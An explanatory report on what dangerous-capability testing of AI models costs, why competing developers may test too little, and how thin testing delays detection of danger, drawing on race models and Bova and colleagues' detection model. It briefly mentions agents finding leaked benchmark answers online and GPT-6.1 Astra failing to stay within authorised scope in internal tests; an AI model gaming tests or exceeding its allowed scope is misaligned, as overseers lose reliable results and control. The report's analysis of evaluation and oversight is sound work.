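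The best model can also be the most expensive to test. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, GPT-6 Astra cost $838 for each task it solved, compared with $19 for Hunyuan hy4, a much weaker model. Kapoor and colleagues left Claude Opus 4.1 out of one web-browsing test because they expected it to cost $20,000, half as much as the rest of the project. Leaving out a strong model is a bigger problem in a dangerous capability test than on a leaderboard, because the strongest models usually matter most in such a test.

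Published prices also need checking, because a budget based on them could be wrong by a factor of ten. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) recalculated the cost of one set of 50 coding tasks as $41.76, although the leaderboard had listed it at $489.29. The difference came from how the leaderboard accounted for cached text, which is text the model has already processed and which developers usually charge less to process again.

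### How many failures are enough

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's $40,000 paid for one run of each combination of model and test. Running each combination eight times would cost about $320,000, according to the Hugging Face article. METR already runs each agent about eight times on each task.

Evaluators need repetition because a model that can do something may still fail at it most of the time. If the true chance of success is *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest success rate that the failures can't rule out at 95% confidence:

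*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If a model fails all ten attempts at a task, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that upper limit to about 3% takes a hundred attempts, all of them failures, and lowering it to 0.3% takes about a thousand. The number of attempts, and therefore the cost, rises about tenfold for each tenfold reduction in the limit.

Evaluators need even more test runs when attackers can retry freely. If each attempt has a 3% chance of success, someone who tries 100 times has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, so evaluators need to see far more than 100 failures to conclude that such an attacker would probably fail.

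Running one model on one task 100 times would cost $16,800 at the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy, or $1 million at the upper limit in METR's training study.

More attempts can't make up for having too few tasks. Kwa and colleagues found that tasks that take people the same time can differ greatly in difficulty for AI models. A model might fail one task a thousand times only because of an obstacle unrelated to the danger. When money is short, it is usually better to run more tasks a few times each and save many repeated attempts for the tasks that most resemble the feared harm.

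### Containment and replacement

Containment is hard to price because much of it is staff time. Engineers build the sandbox once, but someone has to be available to stop the agent throughout every run, including overnight. Spending less on supervision can create other costs, as AISI found when it had to pause its riskiest hacking tests.

Replacing a test means paying again for construction, baselines and checks. One reason to replace a test is saturation, which happens when the strongest models solve nearly every task and the test no longer measures their ability. For METR's time horizon, an early sign of saturation is a very wide range of possible values. Lee reports a range of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks and too few were left to show its limit.

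Tests can become saturated quickly. METR released its expanded set of tasks in January 2026, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the set as nearly saturated. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* describes an earlier case, the biology test Lab-Bench. It came out in July 2024, and by that September OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% on fixing errors in laboratory instructions, compared with about 79% for human experts.

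Leaked answers also make a test useful for less time. Kapoor and colleagues found eight cases in which an agent found answers to a web-browsing test online. Keeping tasks private helps, but it means paying for more original tasks. In his reply to the task contributor, the METR researcher calculated that using only the 32 fully private HCAST tasks would make the uncertainty in METR's trend about seven times as large.

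A new test also makes it harder to compare new results with old ones. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 earlier models on the expanded set, partly because some were no longer publicly available. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55%, while the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The models hadn't changed, so anyone comparing a new score with an old one could mistake a change in the tasks for progress in AI.

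No AI developer appears to have published its total spending on evaluations. Adding up the model fees for the tests described in system cards would leave out staff, failed designs and private tests. Cottier estimates that thorough evaluation costs millions of dollars a year, which gives a sense of scale but isn't any company's budget.

### Where evaluators can save

Sharing results would stop several groups from paying for the same runs. The Hugging Face article describes an AI developer, a university, an auditor and a journalist who each test overlapping sets of models and publish little more than a score. It argues that they should share full records in a standard format. Sharing works well for ordinary benchmarks, but records of a hacking or biology test may contain its answers or instructions for doing harm. Sharing also can't replace independent checks, because an auditor who reuses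 a developer's runs can't discover that the developer ran them badly.

Reusing software saves work. One leaderboard team built shared software for running agents, which cut the time to set up a benchmark from as much as a week of one person's work to hours. But a fault in a shared component can spoil everyone's results, as a fault in the official TAU-bench agent could have done. Using one agent design for every test can also understate what models can do. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, a coding test, an agent built for the task beat the general-purpose one in 11 of 12 comparisons. Evaluators can safely share the software that starts machines and records results, but they should adapt the agent to each dangerous task.

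AI can build tasks cheaply. *AgentSynth* produces six related computer tasks for about $0.60, and *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* also automates task construction. Companies that sell environments for training AI models have a strong incentive to improve these methods. But automation doesn't make human baselines cheaper, and people still have to check that the tasks work and resemble the real danger. Automatically generated cyber ranges, for example, tend to lack a coherent trail of clues from one machine to the next.

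Another way to save money is to test only part of what matters. PaperBench has a cheaper version that grades the agent's code without running it, which cuts the cost from about $9,500 to about $4,200. But o1's scores on the two versions correlated at only 0.48, so the cheaper version only weakly predicts results on the full one.

Running fewer tasks saves less on agent tests than it did on earlier question-and-answer tests. Researchers have cut the computing needed for some question-and-answer tests by a factor of 100 to 200 while still ranking models in nearly the same order. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) addresses the same problem for agents, whose runs on eight benchmarks cost a median of about $800 per agent. According to the Hugging Face article, keeping only the tasks that agents solved in 30% to 70% of earlier attempts reduces costs by a factor of 2 to 3.5.

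That method works for a leaderboard, which only has to rank models, but it works poorly for dangerous capability tests because it discards the tasks that almost no model has solved. Evaluators need to know when a model first succeeds at such a task, for example taking over a hardened network.

Testing in stages avoids some of this loss. Evaluators can screen every model on cheap, easy tasks and run the full environments only on the models that do well. But the strongest models, which most need testing, already pass most cheap tests, so staging saves the least on them.

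## Why competing developers may test too little

A developer pays for its own tests, but much of the benefit goes to people outside the company whom an undetected danger would have hurt. Several researchers have argued on these grounds that competition leads developers to test too little. The argument has four premises:

- Good tests cost money and delay a model's release.
- Releasing first wins customers and revenue that would otherwise go to rivals.
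- Most of the harm from an undetected danger falls on people other than the developer.
- Rivals and buyers can't easily see how well a developer tested its model.

If all four premises hold, a developer that tests thoroughly falls behind its competitors and gets little credit for testing, so each developer tests less than would be best for everyone. But each premise is a matter of degree. The head start from testing less might be too small to justify the risk, and a developer that expected to pay for most of the harm would want to know about it in advance.

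### What the race models assume

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives an early mathematical version of the argument. In the model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so a weak team can catch up by being less careful. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster. A team gets 1 if its own project succeeds, 1 − *e* if a rival's does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* ("enmity") is how much a team minds losing.

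If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero where that number is negative. When μ and *e* are both 1, the risk is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Halving the enmity, *e*, removes the risk for two teams and lowers it to 60% for five.

Knowing more about capabilities can increase risk. For two teams with full enmity, the risk rises from 50% to 67% if each team knows its own capability, whether or not it also knows the other's. *Information Hazards in AI Races* qualifies this result, finding that teams may cut corners to win if they learn they are close, but may compete less if they learn they are far apart.

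This model includes no outsiders. The winner loses its whole prize if there is a disaster, but teams still take the risk because they want to beat each other. Making developers suffer from their own failures may therefore not be enough to make them careful.

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then all at OpenAI, treat AI developers as ordinary companies. Customers, courts and regulators usually give companies reasons to make safe products. They argue that these pressures are weaker in AI because buyers and regulators can't easily judge a system's safety and much of the harm falls on third parties. They add that competition weakens the pressures further by making speed more valuable. The argument assumes at least a moderate advantage to being first. It also assumes that companies care only about profit, which Askell and colleagues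 call a worst case and don't find plausible.

They also ask why drug companies, which gain a lot from reaching the market early, don't race to the bottom on safety. They think the most likely answer is that regulation, liability and market pressure already make those companies pay for safety failures. If that is right, competition undermines safety only where those pressures are missing.

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which developers copy whichever strategy earns the most. Safe developers pay a cost and advance at normal speed. Unsafe ones advance *s* times as fast, but they may be caught, and with probability *p* they suffer a setback that wipes out their earnings. When the race is short and the final prize is large, developers as a group do better by being safe if *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*, but safe behaviour spreads only if *p* is above a higher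 threshold, 1 − 1/(3*s*).

Private and collective interests conflict only between those two values. If cutting corners makes a developer 50% faster, that range runs from 33% to 78%. Above it, fear of a setback is enough to stop developers from cutting corners. Below it, collective welfare in the model is higher when developers take risks, and Han and colleagues warn that regulation there could do more harm than good. But they measure welfare as the developers' average payoff, so their warning is a poor guide to an AI model that could help someone attack a hospital, because the measure leaves out the patients' losses.

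Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure how much of the extra risk from racing comes from the contest itself and how much from each company ignoring the risk it imposes on its rivals. The paper's example has three companies and covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Racing companies get through this period in 18 months, while a common rule on research would stretch it to 69 months. The contest accounts for 65% of the extra risk if racing carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, and 44% if the chance is 25%.

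These percentages depend heavily on Gan's assumptions. Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing companies would choose to spend half their computing on research, and took the 75% from another group's scenario. The model also holds safety work fixed, so it describes how fast companies move but not how much they test. It is useful here because it separates two causes that need different remedies. Liability can make a company count more of the harm it does, but it doesn't change the prize for winning.

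### A game between two developers

A small game shows how the conclusion depends on the quantities. It is illustrative, and the numbers aren't estimates for any real company.

Suppose two developers compete for a prize worth 100. Each can spend 5 to test its model, or rush and release it untested. An untested release causes an expected harm of 20, half of which falls on the developer and half on outsiders. Testing removes this harm completely. If both developers make the same choice, they split the prize equally. If only one rushes, it takes 80.

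If both developers test, each gets 50 − 5 = 45. If both rush, each gets 50 − 10 = 40. If only one rushes, it gets 80 − 10 = 70 and the other gets 20 − 5 = 15. Each developer therefore does better by rushing, whatever the other does. It gets 70 instead of 45 if the other tests, and 40 instead of 15 if the other rushes. Yet both would do better if both tested than if both rushed, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma.

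The table changes the lone rusher's share of the prize and the part of the harm that a rusher bears.

| Rusher's prize | Harm it bears | Both test | Both rush | Lone rusher | Lone tester | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | Half | 45 | 40 | 70 | 15 | Both rush, though both would prefer to test |
| 80 | A tenth | 45 | 48 | 78 | 15 | Both rush and neither regrets it |
| 80 | All | 45 | 30 | 60 | 15 | Both rush, though both would prefer to test |
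| 60 | Half | 45 | 40 | 50 | 35 | Both rush, though both would prefer to test |
| 60 | All | 45 | 30 | 40 | 35 | Both test |

If *w* is the prize for a developer that rushes alone and *b* is the fraction of the harm it bears, the developer gains by rushing whenever *w* − 45 is greater than 20*b*. Both developers are better off if both test whenever they bear more than a quarter of the harm (20*b* > 5).

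When a developer that rushes bears only a tenth of the harm, an industry agreement can't solve the problem of too little testing, because the developers have no reason to make one. They each earn 3 more by rushing than by testing, while outsiders suffer an expected loss of 36.

Full liability isn't enough either if the prize for being first is large. A developer that rushes alone, takes 80 and pays for all the harm still earns 60, more than the 45 it would get by testing. In this example, testing becomes the better choice only with both a smaller head start and more liability.

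Weak tests also reduce the incentive to test. Suppose a test catches only half of the danger in the last row of the table. If both developers test, each now gets 35, because each still bears an expected harm of 10. A developer who rushes while the other tests gets 40, so rushing is again the better choice.

Real developers release models repeatedly, so they can punish each other for not testing. In the original version of the game, each might promise to test for as long as the other does and to rush forever once the other cheats. A developer that cheats earns 70 in that round and 40 in every later one, while two developers that keep testing each earn 45 every round. Keeping the promise is worthwhile if a developer values the next round at least 83% as much as the current one. That looks achievable for companies that release several models a year, but the threat works only if each can tell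 whether the other tested.

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that every developer should have to wait the same fixed number of days, starting at ten and perhaps rising to 90, before using a new model internally for anything except safety tests. The wait would begin when the developer filed a fingerprint of the model with an auditor. Developers could still waste the time, but they would no longer get a model into use sooner by skipping tests.

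If only one company adopts the common pace in Gan's model, safety improves much less than if all do, because its rivals slow down only part of the way. Gan applies the same reasoning to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed on 29 September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but has no penalties and sets no limit on speed. Audits might lead companies to do more safety work, but in the model, requiring every company to devote a quarter of its computing to safety lowers the risk of catastrophe only from 75% to 54%, compared with 4% under a common pace.

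### How much time testers get

The best-known evidence that competition reduces testing is a Financial Times report from April 2025. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, GPT-4 went through six months of testing, but testers of OpenAI's o3 had only days. People involved said the work was less thorough and short of resources, and that OpenAI wanted to keep up with competitors such as Meta, Google and xAI.

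The report also found that some of the more demanding tests had lapsed. OpenAI had committed to tests in which specialists give a model extra training to see whether it could help with biological weapons. These tests require custom data and outside experts, and OpenAI had run them only on older, less capable models. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient and that it had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

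Later testing periods were short but did not steadily shrink. METR received an earlier version of GPT-4.5 a week before its release in February 2025, and had four weeks with GPT-5 that summer. SecureBio had four business days with Astra in 2026, one fewer than OpenAI had agreed to, according to NPR, and had to reduce the scope of its assessment. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice, and he expects this to get worse.

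Those periods cover only outsiders' access. A developer may have been testing the same model for months, and automated tests can do in a day what once took weeks. But some dangerous capability tests can't be hurried. The novices in the Cambridge laboratory trial needed eight weeks. GPT-6 Astra's median run on AISI's Zero Energy network took nearly 43 hours, so an evaluator with the six calendar days SecureBio had could complete only three such runs in sequence.

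Running many attempts at once would help, but evaluators can't always do so. Axios reports that they often share a single connection to the model with other testers and quickly reach its usage limits. METR (2026) had much better access when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, receiving the final model, a "railfree" version and the model's raw reasoning.

The short periods could have other causes besides competition. A company may worry that an unreleased model will leak, or may finish training the final version only shortly before release. Both problems have solutions that take time or money, but outside evaluators can't make companies adopt them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". Former METR researcher Lawrence Chan similarly told Axios that because access is voluntary, evaluators have to stay on good terms with the companies.

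Money seems to be less of a constraint than time. OpenAI used computing equivalent to more than 700,000 hours on A100 chips to search automatically for ways around GPT-5.6's safeguards. At an assumed $1 an hour, that comes to about $700,000 for one part of testing one model family. The search tested safeguards, not dangerous capabilities, and the results had an obvious commercial use because OpenAI could fix the weaknesses before customers found them. A developer can also run such a search on its own computers while other work continues. A laboratory trial has no such obvious commercial use, and a developer can't run one on its computers alongside other work.

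Testing just before release may miss the period that matters most. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, argues that a capable model with bad goals would do damage during training or internal tests. The Hugging Face breach, for example, happened before the models were available to the public. If evaluators need to work on a model throughout its development, a few extra days of testing before launch won't be enough.

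### How much being first is worth

The argument is weakest where it assumes that the first company to release gains a large advantage. Askell and colleagues cite research suggesting that latecomers often do better, because they can copy the leader's work, learn what customers want and wait for regulations to become clear. AI development also has no obvious end point, so a company may have to keep improving its systems just to stay ahead. This rewards speed whenever the gap is small, but lets a company with a comfortable lead be more cautious.

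In *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) take the opposite view. They think AI products benefit from strong network effects, meaning each new user makes the product more attractive to others. They add that a company can guess when its rivals will release and treat that date as a deadline for its own tests.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that racing is in a racer's own interest. It argues that racing increases risks that the racer shares, may bring smaller benefits than people assume, and makes opponents more likely to race in return. If these objections hold, a developer that rushes in the game above would bear more harm and win a smaller prize. If both changes were large enough, a well-informed developer would test without anyone forcing it to.

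But companies act on what they believe about the race, and at least one has behaved as if falling behind were a serious danger. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. The change concerned pausing and not testing, so it doesn't show that Anthropic tests less. But it does make a bad test result less likely to lead to a pause when the company lacks a significant lead, which is the situation the race models describe.

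*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found a similar pattern on a small scale. Participants chose between safe and unsafe development while racing an opponent. Their choices depended on what the opponent had just done, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. The participants had no boards, lawyers or safety teams, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often companies neglect safety. But it suggests that outside evaluators, who understandably concentrate on the leader, should also watch the developers in second or third place, who may be the most tempted to test too little.

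### Who pays for the harm, and who can see the testing

A developer's share of the harm depends on the kind of harm. The models by Armstrong and colleagues and by Gan concern catastrophes that would ruin the developers along with everyone else. A developer has a strong reason to avoid those if it believes they could happen. Most damage from an AI model used for hacking would be less dramatic and more widely spread. Thousands of companies might each lose money to intruders, and it would be hard to prove which AI model the intruders had used.

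Liability law could shift some of this cost back to the developer, but Askell and colleagues point out that courts may struggle to hold any one company responsible for diffuse harm, and that a company can't pay out more than it has. The severe harms that OpenAI's framework covers can run to hundreds of billions of dollars. A company that could go bankrupt long before paying that much has little financial reason to distinguish a very large disaster from an even larger one.

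Reputation may be a stronger incentive to test, because customers can leave without going to court. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) includes this effect in a race model where each developer's market share depends on its speed. An unsafe developer may be found out, and then nobody adopts its product and it earns nothing.

By default, Han and colleagues' related model assumes that the market is worth 4 in each round, safety costs 1 and unsafe developers are 50% faster. Two safe developers earn 1 each per round. An unsafe developer facing a safe one takes 60% of the market, or 2.4, so on average it earns more than it would by being safe unless its chance of exposure is above 58%. This calculation leaves out the final prize, which would make unsafe development more attractive, and the risk of a setback, which would make it less attractive.

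A developer probably doesn't face anything close to a 58% chance of being exposed for thin testing. Outsiders learn about testing mainly from system cards, and NPR notes that these can give few details of how a developer reached its results. For example, The Decoder reports that OpenAI's safety report on o3-mini said an older model, GPT-4o, could solve a certain biological task after extra training, but gave no comparable result for newer models. Even METR, an outside evaluator with unusually deep access to GPT-5.6 Sol, needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal teams to publish its post, because it had received sensitive information.

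Some of this secrecy would be easy to remove. The public knows that SecureBio had four days for its tests because SecureBio follows AEF-1, a voluntary standard that asks evaluators to disclose their working conditions and conflicts of interest. A buyer can learn from such a disclosure that the tests were rushed, though not whether they were good.

Askell and colleagues stress that the people who run and work for AI companies care about what their products do as well as about profit, and that this concern nearly always favours caution. It is probably the main reason developers test as much as they do when no law requires it and customers can't check. It is hard to know how much this concern would still influence developers if a rival were ahead.

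### Releases that tests delayed

Several events in 2026 count against the argument. In August, OpenAI held back some of its work on Astra. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the company went further the following month and shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. ETV Bharat also reported a delay at Meta in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

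These decisions show that competing developers don't always rush. Delaying a flagship model is expensive, and a company that cared only about speed would have avoided the tests that led to the delay.

The delays do fit the game if its quantities changed. The Hugging Face breach made a dangerous model's effects visible and revealed which company was responsible, so OpenAI could expect to bear much more of the damage from another failure. Regulators and customers were watching. The game predicts more caution in those conditions, but also that the caution will fade if attention moves elsewhere.

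A developer that acts on bad results may still not look hard enough for them. GPT-6.1 Astra failed a test of whether it would stay within bounds, not a test of what it was able to do. If a developer never runs an eight-week laboratory trial, no alarming result from it can delay a release, and nobody outside the company will notice that the trial is missing. Delayed releases therefore show that developers take some of their tests seriously, but not how many dangers they failed to test for.

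### The market for training environments

Developers do pay large sums for realistic environments to train agents. A training environment imitates an app, a website or a computer network, and includes tasks and a program that scores the agent's attempts. The agent learns from these scores by trial and error. A test environment has almost all the same parts.

TechCrunch's *Silicon Valley bets big on 'environments' to train AI agents* (2025) relayed a report that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on such environments over the following year. The figure comes from a discussion rather than from accounts, and it is a year old in a fast-moving market. Even so, it is far more than the millions of dollars a year that Cottier estimated for thorough evaluation, and would be over 100 times as much if evaluation cost $10 million a year.

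Some of the money spent on training also helps evaluators. It pays for better software to run thousands of virtual machines, for imitation websites, and for methods of catching agents that cheat the scorer. It also supports suppliers that can sell to evaluators as well as to training teams.

Much of the work that goes into training environments doesn't carry over to testing for dangerous capabilities, and not only because the subjects differ. An agent learns from tasks that it sometimes completes, so a task that no model ever solves is almost useless for training. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities need those tasks, because they want to know when a model first succeeds. Training also doesn't require a human baseline, since the developer only has to know that the agent is improving. And once a developer has trained a model in an environment, a high score there may show only that the model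 has learned that environment.

Companies that build training environments also compete with evaluators for engineers. TechCrunch reported that one such start-up, Mechanize, was offering software engineers salaries of $500,000. Few evaluators could match that, and engineers who can build a convincing company network are already scarce.

On balance, the market therefore supports the argument that competing developers may test too little. It shows that developers can afford realistic environments and know how to buy them, but they spend most on those that make their own products more capable. A hacking environment bought for training may even create the ability that a danger test is supposed to detect.

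### Which tests a developer prefers

A developer that spends enough on testing may still choose the wrong tests. Bova and colleagues note that companies compete partly on how safe their products appear, which can lead them to test for risks that shrink as models improve. For example, a more capable model may misunderstand fewer instructions. A company can truthfully report this progress without showing whether the same model has become better at breaking into networks.

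Deadlines also bias testing, though less deliberately. Bova and colleagues describe how a team might dismiss an early warning as a false alarm and put its remaining effort into justifying the dismissal. Any new tests it designs for that purpose will tend to make the model look safer than it is. Companies may also report risks only after applying safeguards, then keep training because the reported risk is low, even though the safeguards are new and may fail.

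Developers can also gain from alarming results. Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that dramatic findings attract media attention and imply that the model is powerful. A developer can encourage such findings through the access it gives evaluators and the results it features in its system card. Evaluators have reason to go along because striking results bring them attention too. A model that did something frightening in 1% of runs makes almost as good a headline as one that did it in half, so there is little reward for carefully measuring how often it happens.

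A developer can give in to both temptations by advertising a capability that customers want and reassuring them about one that they don't. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, which had a Critical rating, to vetted customers. A security firm looking for a tool that finds flaws would see that rating as close to a recommendation. No customer wants a model that is good at helping novices grow viruses, so a developer has no comparable reason to pay for a demanding test of that ability.

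This suggests that developers will most often test too little where the results would neither help sell the product nor reassure the public. Long laboratory trials are an obvious example, because they are expensive and may end, as the one in Cambridge did, with too much uncertainty to be useful for publicity.

Leicht also worries that if developers keep publishing alarming results and releasing the models anyway, officials and the public will get used to it, and sceptics will be able to point to earlier warnings that came to nothing. Leicht suggests that evaluations should lead to a clear recommendation about release, and that evaluators should say whether a result concerns the present model or a trend that might matter later. The delays of 2026 show that results can have consequences, but in each case the company that stood to lose from the delay also decided whether the result was bad enough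 to justify it.

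## How thin testing delays the discovery of danger

When developers test too little, they may discover a danger late or miss it altogether. Bova and colleagues built a mathematical model of how this happens. The model uses no data from real tests, so its numbers illustrate how thin testing causes delays but don't measure how long those delays are in practice.

### How the model works

The model represents an AI system's danger as a single number, for example from 0 to 10, that rises as systems improve. Evaluators can't observe this number directly, so they estimate it using tests for different levels. A test for level 7 can detect something only if the system has reached level 7. The evaluators' estimate is the highest level that any test detects, so it can be lower than the true level but never higher.

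Test sensitivity, r(y), describes how densely the tests cover level y. If the true level is T, the probability that the estimate stays at or below y is

exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y to T.

The formula has this form because the estimate stays at or below y only if every test between y and T detects nothing. Suppose that stretch is one unit long and the sensitivity is 2 throughout. If we cut it into ten slices, each has roughly a 20% chance of a detection, and the chance of no detection in any of the ten is 0.8^10, or 11%. With a hundred slices at 2% each, the chance is 13%. As the slices get thinner, it approaches exp(−2), or 13.5%.

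Bova and colleagues assume that test results are permanent, so a test that misses an ability the system already has will keep missing it in later systems. The estimate can therefore rise only when a system reaches a new level or evaluators add tests.

### The chance of missing a threshold

The paper's examples compare a stronger set of tests with a weaker one. The danger threshold is 5, and the true level rises by one at each step until it reaches 10. Sensitivities of 2 and 0.5 reproduce the published results.

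Evaluators miss the crossing completely if the estimate is still below 5 when the true level reaches 10. If sensitivity is constant, the probability of this is 0.005% (exp(−2 × 5)) for the stronger tests and 8.2% (exp(−0.5 × 5)) for the weaker ones.

If danger could rise forever, the average delay before detection would be 1/k steps, where k is the constant sensitivity. Because the scale stops at 10, the average delay among crossings that evaluators do detect is

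1/k − 5e^(−5k) / (1 − e^(−5k)),

which gives 0.50 steps for the stronger tests and 1.55 for the weaker ones.

Suppose evaluators can't afford good tests for the worst dangers, so sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6. The chance of a miss becomes exp(−2 × 1 − 0.1 × 4), or 9.1%, for the stronger tests and exp(−0.5 × 1 − 0.1 × 4), or 40.7%, for the weaker ones. The table also shows the reverse case, in which sensitivity is 0.1 up to level 6 and 2 or 0.5 above it.

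| Sensitivity | Miss, stronger tests | Miss, weaker tests | Delay, stronger tests | Delay, weaker tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.005% | 8.2% | 0.50 steps | 1.55 steps |
| Low above level 6 | 9.1% | 40.7% | 0.47 steps | 1.27 steps |
| Low up to level 6 | 0.03% | 12% | 1.40 steps | 2.17 steps |

The delays in the second row are shorter than those in the first, even though the testing is worse, because the average counts only the crossings that evaluators detect. The worse testing misses many of the crossings that better testing would have detected late. A record of catching dangers quickly can therefore be misleading.

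Only tests at or above the threshold can show that a system has crossed it. If the threshold were 8 and sensitivity were low above level 6, both sets of tests would miss the crossing 82% of the time, no matter how well they covered the lower levels.

### How far the estimate falls short

The paper defines bias as the average estimate minus the true level. The bias must be negative because the estimate can't exceed the true level, although the paper calls it positive at one point. When the true level is 5 and sensitivity is constant, the estimate averages 4.5 with the stronger tests and 3.2 with the weaker ones. If sensitivity drops above level 6, the averages are only 6.4 and 5.4 when the true level is 10. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also warns that most AI risk evaluations tend to underestimate the worst case.

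The formula can also show how much officials should be reassured when tests find nothing. Suppose they think a new model is equally likely to be at level 6 or below level 5, and no test detects level 5 or higher. The chance that the model is at level 6 falls from 50% to 12% if the sensitivity between those levels is 2, and to 38% if it is 0.5. If the sensitivity is 0.1, the chance falls only to 48%, so the officials have learned almost nothing.

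### When investment in new tests falls

Bova and colleagues also simulate a case in which competition leads developers to cut spending on new tests as their systems improve. At first, the estimate becomes more accurate, because early spending paid for tests of dangers that systems haven't reached yet. Once systems outgrow those tests, sensitivity suddenly falls, a large gap opens just past the threshold, and evaluators will probably never detect that a system has crossed it.

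This pattern is dangerous because the estimate looks most reliable shortly before it fails. Measured danger may also level off, either because progress has slowed or because the tests no longer cover the highest levels of danger. The paper doesn't give the numbers behind this simulation, so it shows that such a collapse is possible but can't be used to predict when one will happen.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) argues that benchmarks degrade faster than evaluators can replace them. Tests may therefore become less sensitive even if their budget stays constant.

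### Where to spend a limited budget

The paper's first recommendation is to divide each period's budget between tests near the current estimate and tests for more severe dangers. Evaluators who test only near the estimate fall further behind the actual danger, because the estimate is already too low. Those who test only at a distant threshold can't detect danger as it grows toward that threshold, and may cut spending because nothing seems to be happening. They also have little protection if they set the threshold too high.

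To illustrate the trade-off with the paper's formula, suppose evaluators have five units of coverage, where one unit provides a sensitivity of 1 across one level.

| Where the coverage goes | Average estimate when the true level is 5 | Chance of missing the crossing | Delay if detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly from 0 to 10 | 3.2 | 8.2% | 1.55 steps |
| All from 0 to 5 | 4.0 | 100% | None detected |
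| All from 5 to 10 | 0 | 0.7% | 0.97 steps |
| Half from 0 to 5, half from 5 to 6 | 3.2 | 8.2% | 0.31 steps |

The last plan matches the even spread on early warning and chance of a miss, but detects the crossing much sooner. It works only if evaluators have put the threshold in the right place, because it tests nothing above level 6.

The second recommendation is to start testing early. Evaluators who start late have to achieve the same coverage in less time, with fewer past results to show where danger is rising. When measured danger is rising slowly, the paper suggests publishing predictions before running new tests, including what the results would look like if the current estimate were too low. This would make it harder to explain away a surprising result.

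### Budget cuts in a later model

*On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025) extends this work by replacing the abstract danger scale with METR's measure of how long a task takes people. The simulation runs from 2025 to 2030 and assumes that models' time horizons double about every seven months, which is slower than METR's more recent estimates. The threshold is a horizon of 2^20 seconds, or about 291 hours.

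A fully funded test covers tasks that a model solves anywhere from 90% to 10% of the time. When money is short, evaluators drop the longest tasks first. METR's data suggest that the cost of running a model on a task roughly doubles when the task takes people twice as long. The longest tasks therefore use most of the budget, and halving the budget only cuts the maximum task length by about half.

How much thin testing delays the discovery of danger depends on the scoring method. One method adds up success rates and gives harder tasks more weight. Without the hardest tasks, a model can't earn their points, so its score crosses the threshold late or never. The other method, METR's, fits a curve to a model's successes and failures across task lengths, and it showed no such delay in the simulation, even under large budget cuts.

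Bova recommends METR's method where it is appropriate, but the simulation favours that method by generating results from the same kind of curve that the method fits. Real results are messier, as METR's range of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 shows. A better scoring method can get more information from a modest budget, but it still needs some tasks that the model fails.

### If danger doesn't fit on one scale

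A single danger scale may be plausible even though hacking and virology require different skills, because scores on ordinary benchmarks tend to rise together. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found that a single factor accounts for 79.4% of the variation in its scores.

In a different dataset, described in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the main factor explains only about half of the variation in scores. A weaker second factor separates models that are good at acting through tools from those that are good at vision and mathematics. The five models that lean most towards tool use are all from Anthropic, which suggests that a developer can improve one skill more than others. None of these analyses measures danger directly.

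If one scale doesn't fit, evaluators can apply the model separately to each kind of danger. But the more dangers they test for separately, the more likely they are to miss one. If three dangers are independent and each has an 8.2% chance of being missed, the chance of missing at least one is 23%. Separate scales can also miss harms that require a combination of abilities, such as hacking and persuasion.

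### If tests give false alarms

A false alarm can permanently inflate the estimate in this model, because the highest detection sets the estimate and results are permanent. If each of 50 independent tests had a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be 39%. False alarms would mean that the estimate was no longer a guaranteed lower bound, but they wouldn't make the tests more likely to overlook a real danger.

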